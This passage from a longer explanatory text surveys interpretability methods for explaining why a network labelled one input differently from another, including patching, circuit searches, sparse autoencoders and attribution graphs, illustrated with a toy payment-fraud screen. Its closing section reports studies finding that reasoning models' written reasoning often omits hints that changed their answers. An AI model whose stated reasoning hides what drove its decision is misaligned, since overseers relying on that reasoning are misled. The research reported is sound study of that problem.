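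Denoising can also miss earlier steps, because a late value contains the results of everything before it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early component copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. Restoring the neuron's value alone restores "Prize", so denoising finds only the neuron, while noising also finds the earlier steps. Similarly, restoring a value computed just before a classifier's label may transfer the outcome without showing where the value came from.

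### One connection at a time

Normally, a patched value affects every later component that uses it. Path patching changes only what a single later component receives. Heimersheim and Nanda use path patching to distinguish two arrangements. In one, a component affects the output only through a second component. In the other, the first component affects the output directly, and the second receives its value and amplifies or cancels the effect. Ordinary patching of the two components gives the same results for both arrangements, but path patching can distinguish them because only the second arrangement has a direct connection from the first component to the output.

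On the payment screen, the engineer can give one hidden unit the input value that would mean the customer in case A had announced her travel, while the other unit still receives the original 0.

| Which unit receives B's announcement | Score of A in network 1 | Score of A in network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First unit only | 2 (flag) | 0 (clear) |
| Second unit only | −1 (clear) | 1 (flag) |

These are the same numbers as before, because the announcement is the only input that differs and each network has only one hidden layer. But we can now trace the complete route in each network. It runs from the announcement through the cancelling unit in network 1, and through the first detector in network 2.

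Patching the connections from foreign origin has no effect, because that value is the same for A and B. The engineer can discover the role of origin with a second pair of payments, both from home and only one with an announcement. In network 1, the announcement now switches on the counting unit but not the cancelling unit, and the screen flags the payment. Patching one pair shows where the two runs differ, but not the conditions under which that difference has its effect.

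### Measuring the effect of a patch

Recording only whether the label changes would hide the counting unit in network 1, because copying B's value there moves A's score from 1 to 2 and leaves the flag in place. Researchers therefore usually measure the logit difference, which is the score for one answer minus the score for the other, before the model turns scores into probabilities. If LD is this difference, the size of a denoising effect is

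effect = [LD(patched) − LD(corrupted)] / [LD(clean) − LD(corrupted)].

An effect of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean run's difference. With A as the clean run and the suspicion score in place of LD, network 1's units have effects of −1 and 2, as in the ledger. Values outside 0 to 1 suggest that other components oppose the one under test.

The logit difference, like an attribution of "crow" minus "magpie", is unaffected by anything that raises both answers' scores equally. Heimersheim and Nanda also prefer it to probability because the size of a change in probability depends heavily on the starting point. Adding 2 to a score may raise an answer's probability by 1 percentage point in one run and 40 in another. But the logit difference can rise either because the patch strengthened the right answer or because it weakened the wrong one. A patch that only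 damages the model can look like a partial success, since the corrupted run starts with a much higher score for the wrong answer and the damage can shrink that lead. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the individual scores and using several measures.

Zhang and Nanda show that the choice of what to measure can change which components patching finds. They looked for components in the language model GPT-2 small that help it complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier researchers had found that two attention heads, components that move information between words, work against the right answer. When Zhang and Nanda patched between sentences that differed only in a name, they found both heads if they measured the logit difference, but only one if they measured probability.

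### Searching a large network

A language model has too many connections to choose by hand, so researchers use automated searches to find a circuit, a small part of the network that reproduces most of its behaviour on some task. Conmy and colleagues introduced one of the best-known searches, ACDC, in 2023. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), ACDC starts with the whole network, patches its connections and repeatedly removes those whose replacement affects the output least. The remaining connections form the circuit.

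ACDC needs a great many runs. Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces them with an estimate based on slopes. For a patch from B into A, the estimated effect of a connection is

(value in B − value in A) × slope of the score with respect to that value in run A.

Two ordinary runs and one backward calculation of slopes are enough to score every connection for a pair of inputs, according to *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026).

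The estimate can go badly wrong when a unit switches on between the two cases. In network 1, the cancelling unit is off for A, so its slope there is 0 by the usual convention. EAP therefore estimates that the announcement has no effect through this unit, although path patching shows that this effect lowers the score by 2. EAP correctly estimates a rise of 1 through the counting unit. An engineer who relied on these two estimates would conclude that an announcement makes payment A more suspicious. If the slopes came from run B instead, EAP would find the cancelling unit in network 1 but miss the first detector in network 2, which is off for B.

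EAP-IG addresses this by borrowing from integrated gradients. Its best-known form averages the slope over several inputs on the straight line between A and B. In network 1, the cancelling unit is on at every point after A, so with enough points the estimate approaches the correct value of −2. EAP-IG still multiplies this average slope by the whole change in the internal value, which weights every stretch of the line equally, even though the value might change almost entirely in one stretch. Wu and colleagues' method, CEAP, weights each slope by how much the value changes there. They prove that, when the output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP always ranks the branches by the effect of patching them, while EAP-IG may not.

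### Critical pathways in image classifiers

Researchers had looked for paths in image classifiers before these searches existed, usually without a second case. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) describes a method that Wang and colleagues published in 2018. The method attaches a gate to every channel, the output of one image filter, and adjusts the gates for a single picture so that as many as possible are close to zero while the network still makes the same prediction. The channels that remain open form the picture's critical path.

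*Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) instead looks for one path per class in VGG-16, a standard image network, trained on small pictures of ten kinds of object. It keeps all the filters in the lower layers because they mostly detect basic features that many classes share. In the higher layers, most neurons responded mainly to a single class. This suggests that a bird and a cat should follow much the same path at first and separate near the end.

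Later research supports parts of this account. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021) cites earlier findings that these paths overlap for images of the same class, differ between classes, and also differ for adversarial images. It also proves that pathways selected by each neuron's contribution are locally linear in ReLU networks. *PathFinder* (2022) uses typical paths in digit and face classifiers to identify inputs that take unusual ones. *Understanding the Role of Pathways in a Deep Neural Network* (2024) traces paths from single pixels and finds that the few largest paths tend to pass through the parts of each layer that are important for classification.

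A path that is enough to keep the label "bird" may not explain why the classifier gave that label rather than "cat", because the path can include steps that a cat would also trigger.

Ahmad, Béreux and colleagues, in *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, get closer to patching by intervening on the connections. They work backwards from a class, remove or weaken the connections that leave each node, and keep the nodes whose removal significantly lowers the class's score across many pictures. They repeated the search 1,000 times with connections weakened by different amounts, and between 98% and 100% of the nodes appeared every time. This suggests that the result depends little on the strength of the intervention, but it doesn't show that the same nodes would matter for a different set of pictures. The method also doesn't compare the class with a foil. In one example,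 a network mistook a white wolf for a malamute, and the explanation highlighted the head and body. These may well explain "malamute", but a white wolf also has a head and body, so highlighting them doesn't show why the network chose "malamute" over "white wolf".

### How well the searches do

MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark of Mueller and colleagues, compares circuit searches on several tasks. The two closest to ordinary classification are multiple-choice questions with four answers, one set about the colours of objects and the other about school science. For every question there is a counterfactual version, for example with the answers in a different order. To test a circuit, the benchmark runs the model on the original question but gives every component outside the circuit its value from the counterfactual version. If m is the difference between the scores of the two versions'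 correct answers, the circuit's faithfulness is

f = [m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)] / [m(full model) − m(empty circuit)].

A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit separates the two answers as strongly as the full model does. This is easier to achieve with a larger circuit, so the benchmark tests many sizes and measures the average distance between f and 1, where 0 is the best possible result. The table gives this distance for Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion).

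| Search method | Colours (Qwen, Gemma, Llama) | Easy science (Gemma, Llama) | Hard science (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.73, 0.68, 0.74 | 0.68, 0.74 | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.07, 0.08, 0.09 | 0.04, 0.11 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.08, 0.06, 0.14 | 0.04, 0.11 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over internal values | 0.05, 0.07, 0.13 | 0.04, 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.30, 0.35, 0.32 | 0.33, 0.69 | 0.69 |

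Scoring individual connections works much better than scoring whole components. Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG over inputs is the best method on average across their tasks, but plain EAP does about as well on these multiple-choice questions. Every method in the table except random choice did worst, or tied for worst, on the hard science questions, where the models were also less accurate.

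Exact patching of every connection did surprisingly badly. On the colour questions with Qwen, it scored 0.36, far worse than the 0.07 for EAP, which only approximates exact patching. Mueller and colleagues suggest they may have used too few examples, because exact patching is slow. They also note that it tests each connection separately, which may not predict what happens when a search removes many at once. For instance, neither input to an OR gate looks necessary on its own, but removing both changes the output.

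A competition on the same benchmark brought modest improvements. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team lowered the distance to 0.04 for Qwen's colour questions by averaging four searches. Another team discarded connections whose effect was sometimes positive and sometimes negative, which gave 0.03 on Gemma's easy science questions but 0.45 on Llama's colour questions. A third team scored entire paths from input to output, which is closest to what a path difference requires. It got 0.02 for GPT-2 on sentences like the one about John and Mary, but 0.57 for Qwen. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner. The colour results are uncertain because each test set contains only 50 questions.

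A good faithfulness score doesn't guarantee that a search has found the right connections. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares pairs of circuits of the same size from the same search. In one set of tests, the worse circuit scored higher on faithfulness in 15.9% of pairs from EAP, 24.4% from EAP-IG and 20.6% from ACDC. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that many evaluations keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including those that the search rejected. In their experiments, this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. To address such problems, *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, evaluates circuits on six criteria, including whether a search finds the same circuit again on new data.

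The benchmark also requires its circuits to work across a whole task, which is broader than the customer's question about two payments.

### When another component takes over

Patching can miss an important component if another one compensates for its loss. Suppose an engineer adds a backup unit to network 2, so that

d₁ = ReLU(a − b), d₂ = ReLU(b − a), backup = ReLU(a − b − d₁),

score = d₁ + d₂ + backup.

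The backup is 0 for all four kinds of payment, and the screen works as before. But if the engineer copies the first detector's value from B into A, d₁ falls to 0 and the backup rises to 1. The score stays at 1, so the detector seems irrelevant even though it produced the flag in the actual run.

Language models contain similar backups. When researchers disabled an attention head that helps GPT-2 small pick the right name, another head took over its function. Such compensation is usually incomplete, however. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which later components made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so disabling the original component still had a measurable effect, but one that understated its importance.

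Several methods can expose a backup. In the payment example, denoising finds the first detector because copying its value from A into B raises the score to 1. Path patching can change what the final sum receives from the detector without changing what the backup receives, and then A's score drops to 0. Researchers can also remove suspected backups along with the component they are testing. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) does this to find out whether components that seem weak become necessary. Removing backups fits Miller's definition of a cause, which allows other values to stay fixed while one changes. With the backup fixed at 0, the first detector is a cause of the flag on A. It is still difficult to know which components of a large network to hold fixed, especially if a backup is inactive on every ordinary input.

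### Other pairs, other answers

Patching results depend on the pair of inputs. If the engineer compares A with an unannounced payment at home instead of with B, the cancelling unit in network 1 is off in both runs, so swapping its value has no effect and the counting unit accounts for the whole difference. This dependence is appropriate for a contrastive question, because the comparison case is part of the customer's question. But a single pair can't support a claim about how the screen works in general.

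A second input that represents the contrast poorly also causes problems. Some researchers create the corrupted run by adding random noise to the model's representation of a few words. Zhang and Nanda compared this with replacing the words with similar ones, such as one landmark with another. When they looked for the layers where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, noise produced a peak two to five times as high as replacement did. In the task with names, the results with noise suggested that one attention head works against the right answer, although earlier evidence indicates that it helps. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the network's normal operation, and they recommend replacement. Replacement is also the natural choice for a contrastive explanation, since people who ask why an input was flagged rather than cleared are not asking for a comparison with random noise.

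Even sensible pairs can lead to different circuits for what people consider one task. Wu and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small chooses between singular and plural verbs. The circuits for individual sentences fell into two groups by sentence pattern, with almost no overlap between the groups. Averaging over all the sentences would have mixed the two. Some circuits also perform poorly on the kind of text used to find them. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), 17 of 59 circuits from EAP had a faithfulness below 0.3 on such text, and four did no better than a model with all its components disabled.

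### Repeated searches

Repeating a search on a new sample of examples may produce a different circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this by resampling each dataset 100 times and repeating the search. They calculated the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections in both by the number in either. The average overlap was 0.561, well below the 0.8 they tentatively suggest as a minimum for calling a circuit stable. Changing the search settings could have an even larger effect. For one Llama model, a circuit found with different settings had an overlap of only 0.086 with the most typical one.

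The instability starts with the effects of individual connections. When Méloux and colleagues patched every connection exactly in GPT-2 small, a typical connection's effect varied between inputs by about half its average size. With EAP, the variation was often larger than the average. The search then uses these scores to decide which connections to keep, so small changes in the scores can produce large changes in the circuit.

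One response is to improve the estimates. CEAP's circuits overlapped between samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, without being less faithful. Another is to question whether different circuits amount to different explanations. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a sequence-copying task. The circuits looked different for common and rare words, but connections found only in the rare-word circuits also helped with common words. In four of the five models, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small networks trained to follow two separate rules.

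That reassurance may not apply everywhere. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examines one model on one task and finds that reasonable choices about how to run the search lead to different circuits. These circuits differ in what they do as well as in their connections. They are still more stable than random circuits of the same size, with an instability of 0.27 compared with 0.42. Whether a network has a single correct circuit for a task is a separate question.

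Much of this variation need not affect the answer to the customer's question. Méloux and colleagues point out that a component's effect is well defined for a fixed pair of inputs and can be computed exactly. The score will be −1 every time the engineer patches the cancelling unit from B into A. Her results become uncertain when she averages over many payments, estimates effects from slopes or decides how small an effect to ignore. For a large network, she could shortlist connections with EAP-IG and then measure their exact effects by patching them between A and B, in both directions and in combination.

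The result would be a list of locations. In network 1, the engineer can call the units "counting" and "cancelling" because she can read their formulas. In a large network, she may establish by exact patching that the 212th unit of the ninth layer made the difference between a flag and a clearance, and still have no idea what that unit detects.

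## Graphs of learned features and written reasoning

Many units in large networks respond to several unrelated things, which makes them harder to name. The usual explanation is superposition. A network has to represent more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many units, and each unit helps represent many concepts. If so, the parts worth naming are combinations of units, and researchers have to find these combinations before they can trace a readable path through the network.

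### From units to learned features

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that finds such combinations. It rewrites the list of hidden values x at one place in the original network as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε.

Each v is a fixed combination of units, called a *learned feature* to distinguish it from an input feature such as income. Each f is the activity of that learned feature for the current input, b is a constant, and ε is the error, the part that the other terms don't reproduce. Training reduces the error but penalises activity, so only a few learned features are active at once. The text classifier in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, has 768 hidden values for each word or part of a word, and its autoencoder has 6,144 learned features, at most eight of which can be active at a time. People name a learned feature by reading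 the passages that activate it and looking for a common theme, which they don't always find.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used learned features to explain how a small language model, Pythia-70M, chooses between singular and plural verbs. They compared pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and estimated the effect of patching each feature by averaging slopes at several points, much as EAP-IG does for connections. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while around 1,500 neurons accounted for only half.

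That comparison overstates the advantage of the learned features, because some of the nodes are error terms. A single error term contains a list of unexplained values and can carry far more information than a neuron. The errors made up 1% to 15% of the variation in the hidden values, and removing the errors from the main stream of values between layers severely disrupted the model.

### Nurses, professors and gender

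Marks and colleagues also applied the method to a classifier that distinguishes nurses from professors by their biographies. They trained it only on female nurses and male professors, so gender predicted the label perfectly. Then they tested it on equal numbers of male and female nurses and professors.

The circuit for this classifier had 67 learned features. Marks and colleagues read the passages that activated each one and judged 55 of them irrelevant to the profession, including some that promote words associated with women. They switched these 55 off and, in a second version, also retrained the classifier. The table gives percentages on the balanced test, where 50% in the gender column means the labels were unrelated to gender.

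| Classifier | Correct profession | Label matches gender | Correct in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 learned features off | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| 55 off, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

This is strong evidence that the names were roughly right, since a reader used them to choose which features to remove and the classifier changed as expected. The same procedure failed with neurons because almost none were interpretable. Even when Marks and colleagues used the balanced data to pick 55 neurons to remove, accuracy reached only 75.5%. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the task with a different search and reports similar accuracy with fewer learned features and much less computing time.

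The method doesn't require anyone to suspect gender in advance, as Jacovi and colleagues' study of biographies did. But it measures each feature against zero activity, not against another biography, and combines the results over many people, so the circuit shows what the classifier relied on in general. To find out why it labelled one man a professor and another a nurse, someone would have to compare the classifier's runs on their two biographies.

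### Replacing part of the network

A transcoder describes how a network turns one set of hidden values into the next, while a sparse autoencoder describes only the values at one place. The transcoder imitates a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the block in each layer of a language model that does most of the non-linear calculation apart from attention. It takes the block's input and predicts its output using a few active learned features. Each active feature adds a fixed list of values, multiplied by its activity, to the prediction, so its direct effect on a later learned feature is easy to calculate.

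Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic developed this into attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They used cross-layer transcoders, in which each learned feature takes its input from the hidden values at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*. For an 18-layer language model, their largest transcoder had 10 million learned features, and the replacement model gave the same next word as the original for half of a varied set of prompts. The set excluded prompts that were very easy for the original model or that it got wrong.

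A model that differs half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer, so they adjust it for each prompt:

1. Run the original model and record its values.
2. Fix the attention patterns, which determine how much information each word receives from the others, and the factors that keep values in a normal range.
3. Add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLP's.
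4. Draw an edge from each active learned feature, word or error term to the later features and answers it affects.
5. Prune the nodes and edges with little influence on the answer.

After the third step, the adjusted model gives exactly the original output for this prompt. The strength of an edge is

edge from s to t = activity of s × weight from s to t,

and the edges into a learned feature add up to its input before the threshold that determines whether it is active. Like the formula for one region of a ReLU network, this sum holds for the prompt at hand and may fail for a different one.

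For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph has two main routes to "basketball", one from "plays" and "sport" through features that promote the names of sports in general, and one from "Michael Jordan" through features associated with basketball. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed either group of features in the original model, "basketball" became much less likely, while the other group changed less.

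### What the graphs leave out

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the explained behaviour, but the pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. People then group similar features by hand. For one prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues varied how much they pruned and measured completeness, the share of important influences that comes from words and learned features rather than errors. Completeness was 0.87 for a graph with 236 nodes, 0.70 for one with 55, and 0.58 for one with 27.

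A stricter measure, the replacement score, counts only influence that the graph traces back to the words of the prompt. One example graph had a completeness of 0.80 but a replacement score of 0.61, so about two-fifths of the influence on the answer started in error terms, which have no explanation. The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), reports that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) states that the graphs only partly reveal a model's steps.

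Because these graphs hold attention patterns fixed, they can leave out how a model chose between options. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to choose the year the Second World War ended from three lettered options, the graph traced its answer, "B", to features that respond to the letter of the correct option. It didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because that happened through attention. A graph of a language model that classifies payments by choosing between lettered labels could leave out the same step.

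The payment screen also shows how a transcoder can reproduce a layer's output but misrepresent how the layer computes it. Suppose an engineer trains a transcoder to imitate the hidden layer of network 1, which counts the yes answers and cancels the score when there are two. Network 2 gives the same score for all four payments, but its two detectors are active less often than network 1's units, so the penalty on activity favours them. The transcoder could therefore learn the detectors and reproduce every score exactly. Its graph for payment B would contain no active feature, although network 1 had used two active units that cancelled. Patching network 1's units would expose the mistake, but changing a detector's activity wouldn't, because that changes the layer's output and not the units inside it.

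Ameisen and colleagues accept that a transcoder with no error could still work differently from the original model. They tested how well the graphs predicted the effects of changing the original model. The influence of one learned feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first. One layer after a change, the directions in which values had moved in the original model and the transcoder-based model had a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical. The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers.

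### Graphs for image classifiers

By 2026, researchers had applied these methods to vision transformers, which process a picture as a series of patches. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that classification stayed close to the original when transcoders replaced the MLPs in the last few layers. Classification got worse when transcoders replaced the MLPs in every layer for every patch, apparently because the early calculations on patches are hard to imitate. A graph that covers only the late layers could show how a network gets from "beak" to "crow", but not how it recognised the beak.

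In the graphs from *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026), transcoders keep the 1,024 most active features at each step. The edges account exactly for a later feature's activity only if that feature is among those kept. Comparing two pictures therefore also requires explaining why a feature was kept for one and not the other. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the graphs to Gemma-3-4b-it, a model that handles both pictures and text, but still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit.

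*Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) finds a circuit of connections for each class in an image model and measures how much the circuits overlap. The circuits for two breeds of corgi shared many more connections with each other than with the circuit for a revolver, and the revolver circuit was most similar to those for rifles. This agrees with the idea that similar classes share most of their path. But repeated searches for the same class gave different circuits around a common core, so some of the difference between two classes may be due to the search. The comparison is also between whole classes, so it does not explain why two particular pictures got different labels.

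### Subtracting one graph from another

To compare two inputs with different labels, one would build both graphs with the same replacement model, match their learned features, and subtract one graph from the other. One would then confirm the differences by patching the original network. Both graphs should explain the same score, such as "flag" minus "clear". *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) shows that graphs can explain this kind of score, since its own graphs explain a weighted sum of hidden values instead of a single output word.

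The matching has to include features that are active in only one of the two runs. An ordinary graph leaves out inactive features, so in network 1 the graph for payment A would omit the cancelling unit, even though its inactivity is part of the reason for the flag. Ameisen and colleagues had the same difficulty when they studied why a model answers some questions and declines others. They compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, "Michael Batkin", and examined features that were active in at least one prompt of each pair. They found that features for known people suppress a group of "can't answer" features. This suppression is a path difference between the two outcomes and works much like the cancelling unit.

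The most complete version of the procedure compares two models. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) edited the weights of the language model Gemma-2-2B so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris. They built a graph for each of the original and edited models, using the same prompt and transcoder so that they could match features directly.

Subtraction alone narrowed the search very little. Across 500 edits of this kind, features that counted as newly active covered 94.4% of the edited model's graph. Friedman and Song therefore measured how much features changed on prompts that the edit should not affect. Keeping only the features that changed by more than almost all of these changes reduced the share to 14.0%.

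They then tested groups of features by patching them in the unedited model. For 24 edits, the top 5% of features from the comparison raised the new answer's score by 9.98 before filtering, while the same number of features chosen for their influence in one graph raised it by 5.90. The two methods lowered the old answer's score by about the same amount before filtering (42.4 and 41.3), but the single-graph method lowered it more after filtering (35.3 against 24.8). Comparing the graphs therefore helped find features that promoted the new answer, but had no clear advantage in finding those that had supported the old one.

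Editing the model in this experiment made the transcoder less accurate for the edited fact. Comparing two inputs would avoid this weakness, but two biographies have different words in different places, so their features are harder to match than those from two runs on the same prompt. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) averages features over each turn of a conversation, which makes exact word positions less important. To find which of twelve instructions led to a reply, it compares each question's graph with one for a neutral question. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) contrasts inputs and outcomes together by looking for components whose change between "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is" matches the direction from "Rome" to "Paris".

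Between them, these projects therefore demonstrate each step, but none subtracts the graphs of two inputs that one classifier labelled differently and then tests the result. The verb experiments by Marks and colleagues come close. They start from two inputs and measure how much each learned feature contributes to the difference, so there are no separate graphs to subtract.

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) compare outcomes across many graphs. They built a graph for each step that the language model Llama 3.1 8B wrote while solving problems, and trained a separate classifier to predict from the graph's structure whether the step was wrong. On arithmetic, the classifier scored 92.5, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, while the best method that didn't use graphs scored 76.5. On school mathematics problems, the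 scores were 70.2 and 62.6. The researchers also corrected some faulty steps by changing individual learned features. However, the signs of error varied between kinds of problem, and a structural sign such as the number of active features does not by itself explain why a particular step went wrong.

### One network, many explanations

All of these comparisons assume that a network has only one path to describe. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* using XOR, the rule the payment screen follows. They trained a network small enough to check exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three units each, and looked for explanations in two ways.

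First, they searched for parts of the network that still gave the right answers with everything else deleted, and found 85. They then tried to read the units in each part as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found an average of 536 readings per part that fitted the units' values.

Second, they started from two possible algorithms and intervened on units to find ones that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms.

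As the hidden layers grew from two to five units, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several rules at once reduced the number, possibly because it left fewer spare units.

This abundance comes partly from a lenient test. A part of the network passes if it gives the right answers after everything else is removed, even if the whole network did not use that part. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to give a causal reason for leaving a component out. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough, because one extra unit is a weak reason to reject a different explanation.

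A given patch between two payments still has a definite effect, so the result does not make every contrastive answer arbitrary either. The ambiguity is about which part of the network to call the mechanism and what its units represent. Méloux and colleagues also consider the reply that an explanation needs only to predict and control behaviour. That standard would satisfy an engineer whose explanation correctly predicts every fault she cares about, but two explanations that both fit the outputs may predict different faults.

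Evidence from larger models is mixed. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour in one model. Bayat Makou and colleagues find multiple circuits for the same behaviour in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but leave open whether this also happens with circuits of learned features. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative circuits are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high. Close scores are one of the main reasons for asking a contrastive question, so these questions often concern cases where alternative circuits are common.

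The choice of parts also affects what a comparison finds. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits of large components use mostly the same MLPs whatever the task, whereas circuits of neurons differ even between examples of one task. A comparison of two payments could therefore miss the difference if it uses large components, or find many differences that apply to no other pair if it uses neurons.

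### What a mapping proves

Méloux and colleagues' second approach uses causal abstraction, a formal account of what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. It requires a mapping from the network's hidden values to the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same result as making the corresponding change in the network.

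Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this means very little if the mapping is unrestricted, because under fairly weak assumptions any network can then be mapped onto any algorithm that gives the same outputs. The main assumption is that different inputs always produce different hidden values. The hidden values therefore contain all the information about the input, and a complicated enough mapping can itself perform the algorithm's computation.

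Sutter and colleagues confirmed this with untrained language models that had random weights. When the task was to complete sentences about people such as John and Mary, they found mappings that correctly predicted the result of every intervention. The mappings could be simpler for trained models, which suggests that a mapping's complexity provides some information that accuracy alone does not.

The theorem doesn't apply to networks 1 and 2 because each gives some different payments the same hidden values. Network 1 gives the two suspicious payments the same values, so no mapping could recover network 2's separate detectors from them. Network 2 gives the two harmless payments the same values, so no mapping could recover network 1's counts of 2 for one and 0 for the other. An engineer therefore can't mistake one network for the other, whatever mapping she tries. Large networks rarely give two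 different inputs identical hidden values, so they usually lack this safeguard.

The usual remedy is to allow only linear mappings, which can rotate or rescale the hidden values but can't perform complicated computations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends causal abstraction and treats the choice of mappings as part of the question of what counts as a representation. It notes that researchers had found non-linearly represented causal variables in small networks, but not yet in pretrained large language models. On that evidence, allowing only linear mappings would exclude little.

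*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that the restriction is not a complete safeguard, because some linear mappings combine unrelated features into an imitation of the variable a researcher expects to find. In one experiment, a more flexible mapping made it appear that the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. The paper also cites growing evidence that models use more complex representations, so a mapping that is too simple may miss a real variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even exact agreement under intervention does not show where the network represents each variable. Calculating a path difference requires that location, because it determines which values to compare.

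### Networks trained to have short paths

Another approach is to train a network whose computation is easier to read. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most of their weights held at zero, so each unit has few connections. On a set of simple tasks, their circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. Keeping only the circuit preserved performance on the task, and removing only the circuit severely reduced performance. The removal test guards against one of the problems in Méloux and colleagues' experiment, where a part could be sufficient without being what the network used.

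*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that many of the remaining weights each have a recognisable function, which is far less common in ordinary models. If such a model gave two inputs different labels, we would have fewer steps to compare, and more of those steps would have a recognisable function. Even a small circuit may not be unique, though, since Méloux and colleagues found tens of thousands of interpretations of a network with six hidden units.

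A sparse model also doesn't explain the ordinary model that a bank already uses. Researchers have trained "bridges", linear maps that translate between the hidden values of a sparse model and those of an existing one. A path found in the sparse model is then a hypothesis about the existing model, and that hypothesis still has to be tested by intervention.

### Reasoning in words

Language models can also act as classifiers. A bank could describe a payment in a prompt and ask whether to flag it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. For example, a model might write that the payment is suspicious because it came from abroad and the customer hadn't announced any travel. This text is to some extent a readable path from input to label, because the model produces each word partly from the words before it. But the model also uses hidden values that never appear in the text, and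 these may have determined the label.

Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer to the suggested one, the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. The experiment has the same form as the customer's second question, and the written reasoning usually omitted the hint, which was the difference between the two inputs.

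The evaluation organisation METR replied in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that a model can use such hints so easily that it doesn't need to write about them. When using a hint took several steps of working, the written reasoning usually revealed that the model had used it. This is reassuring for complicated decisions, but a model may not need any written working to label a short payment description.

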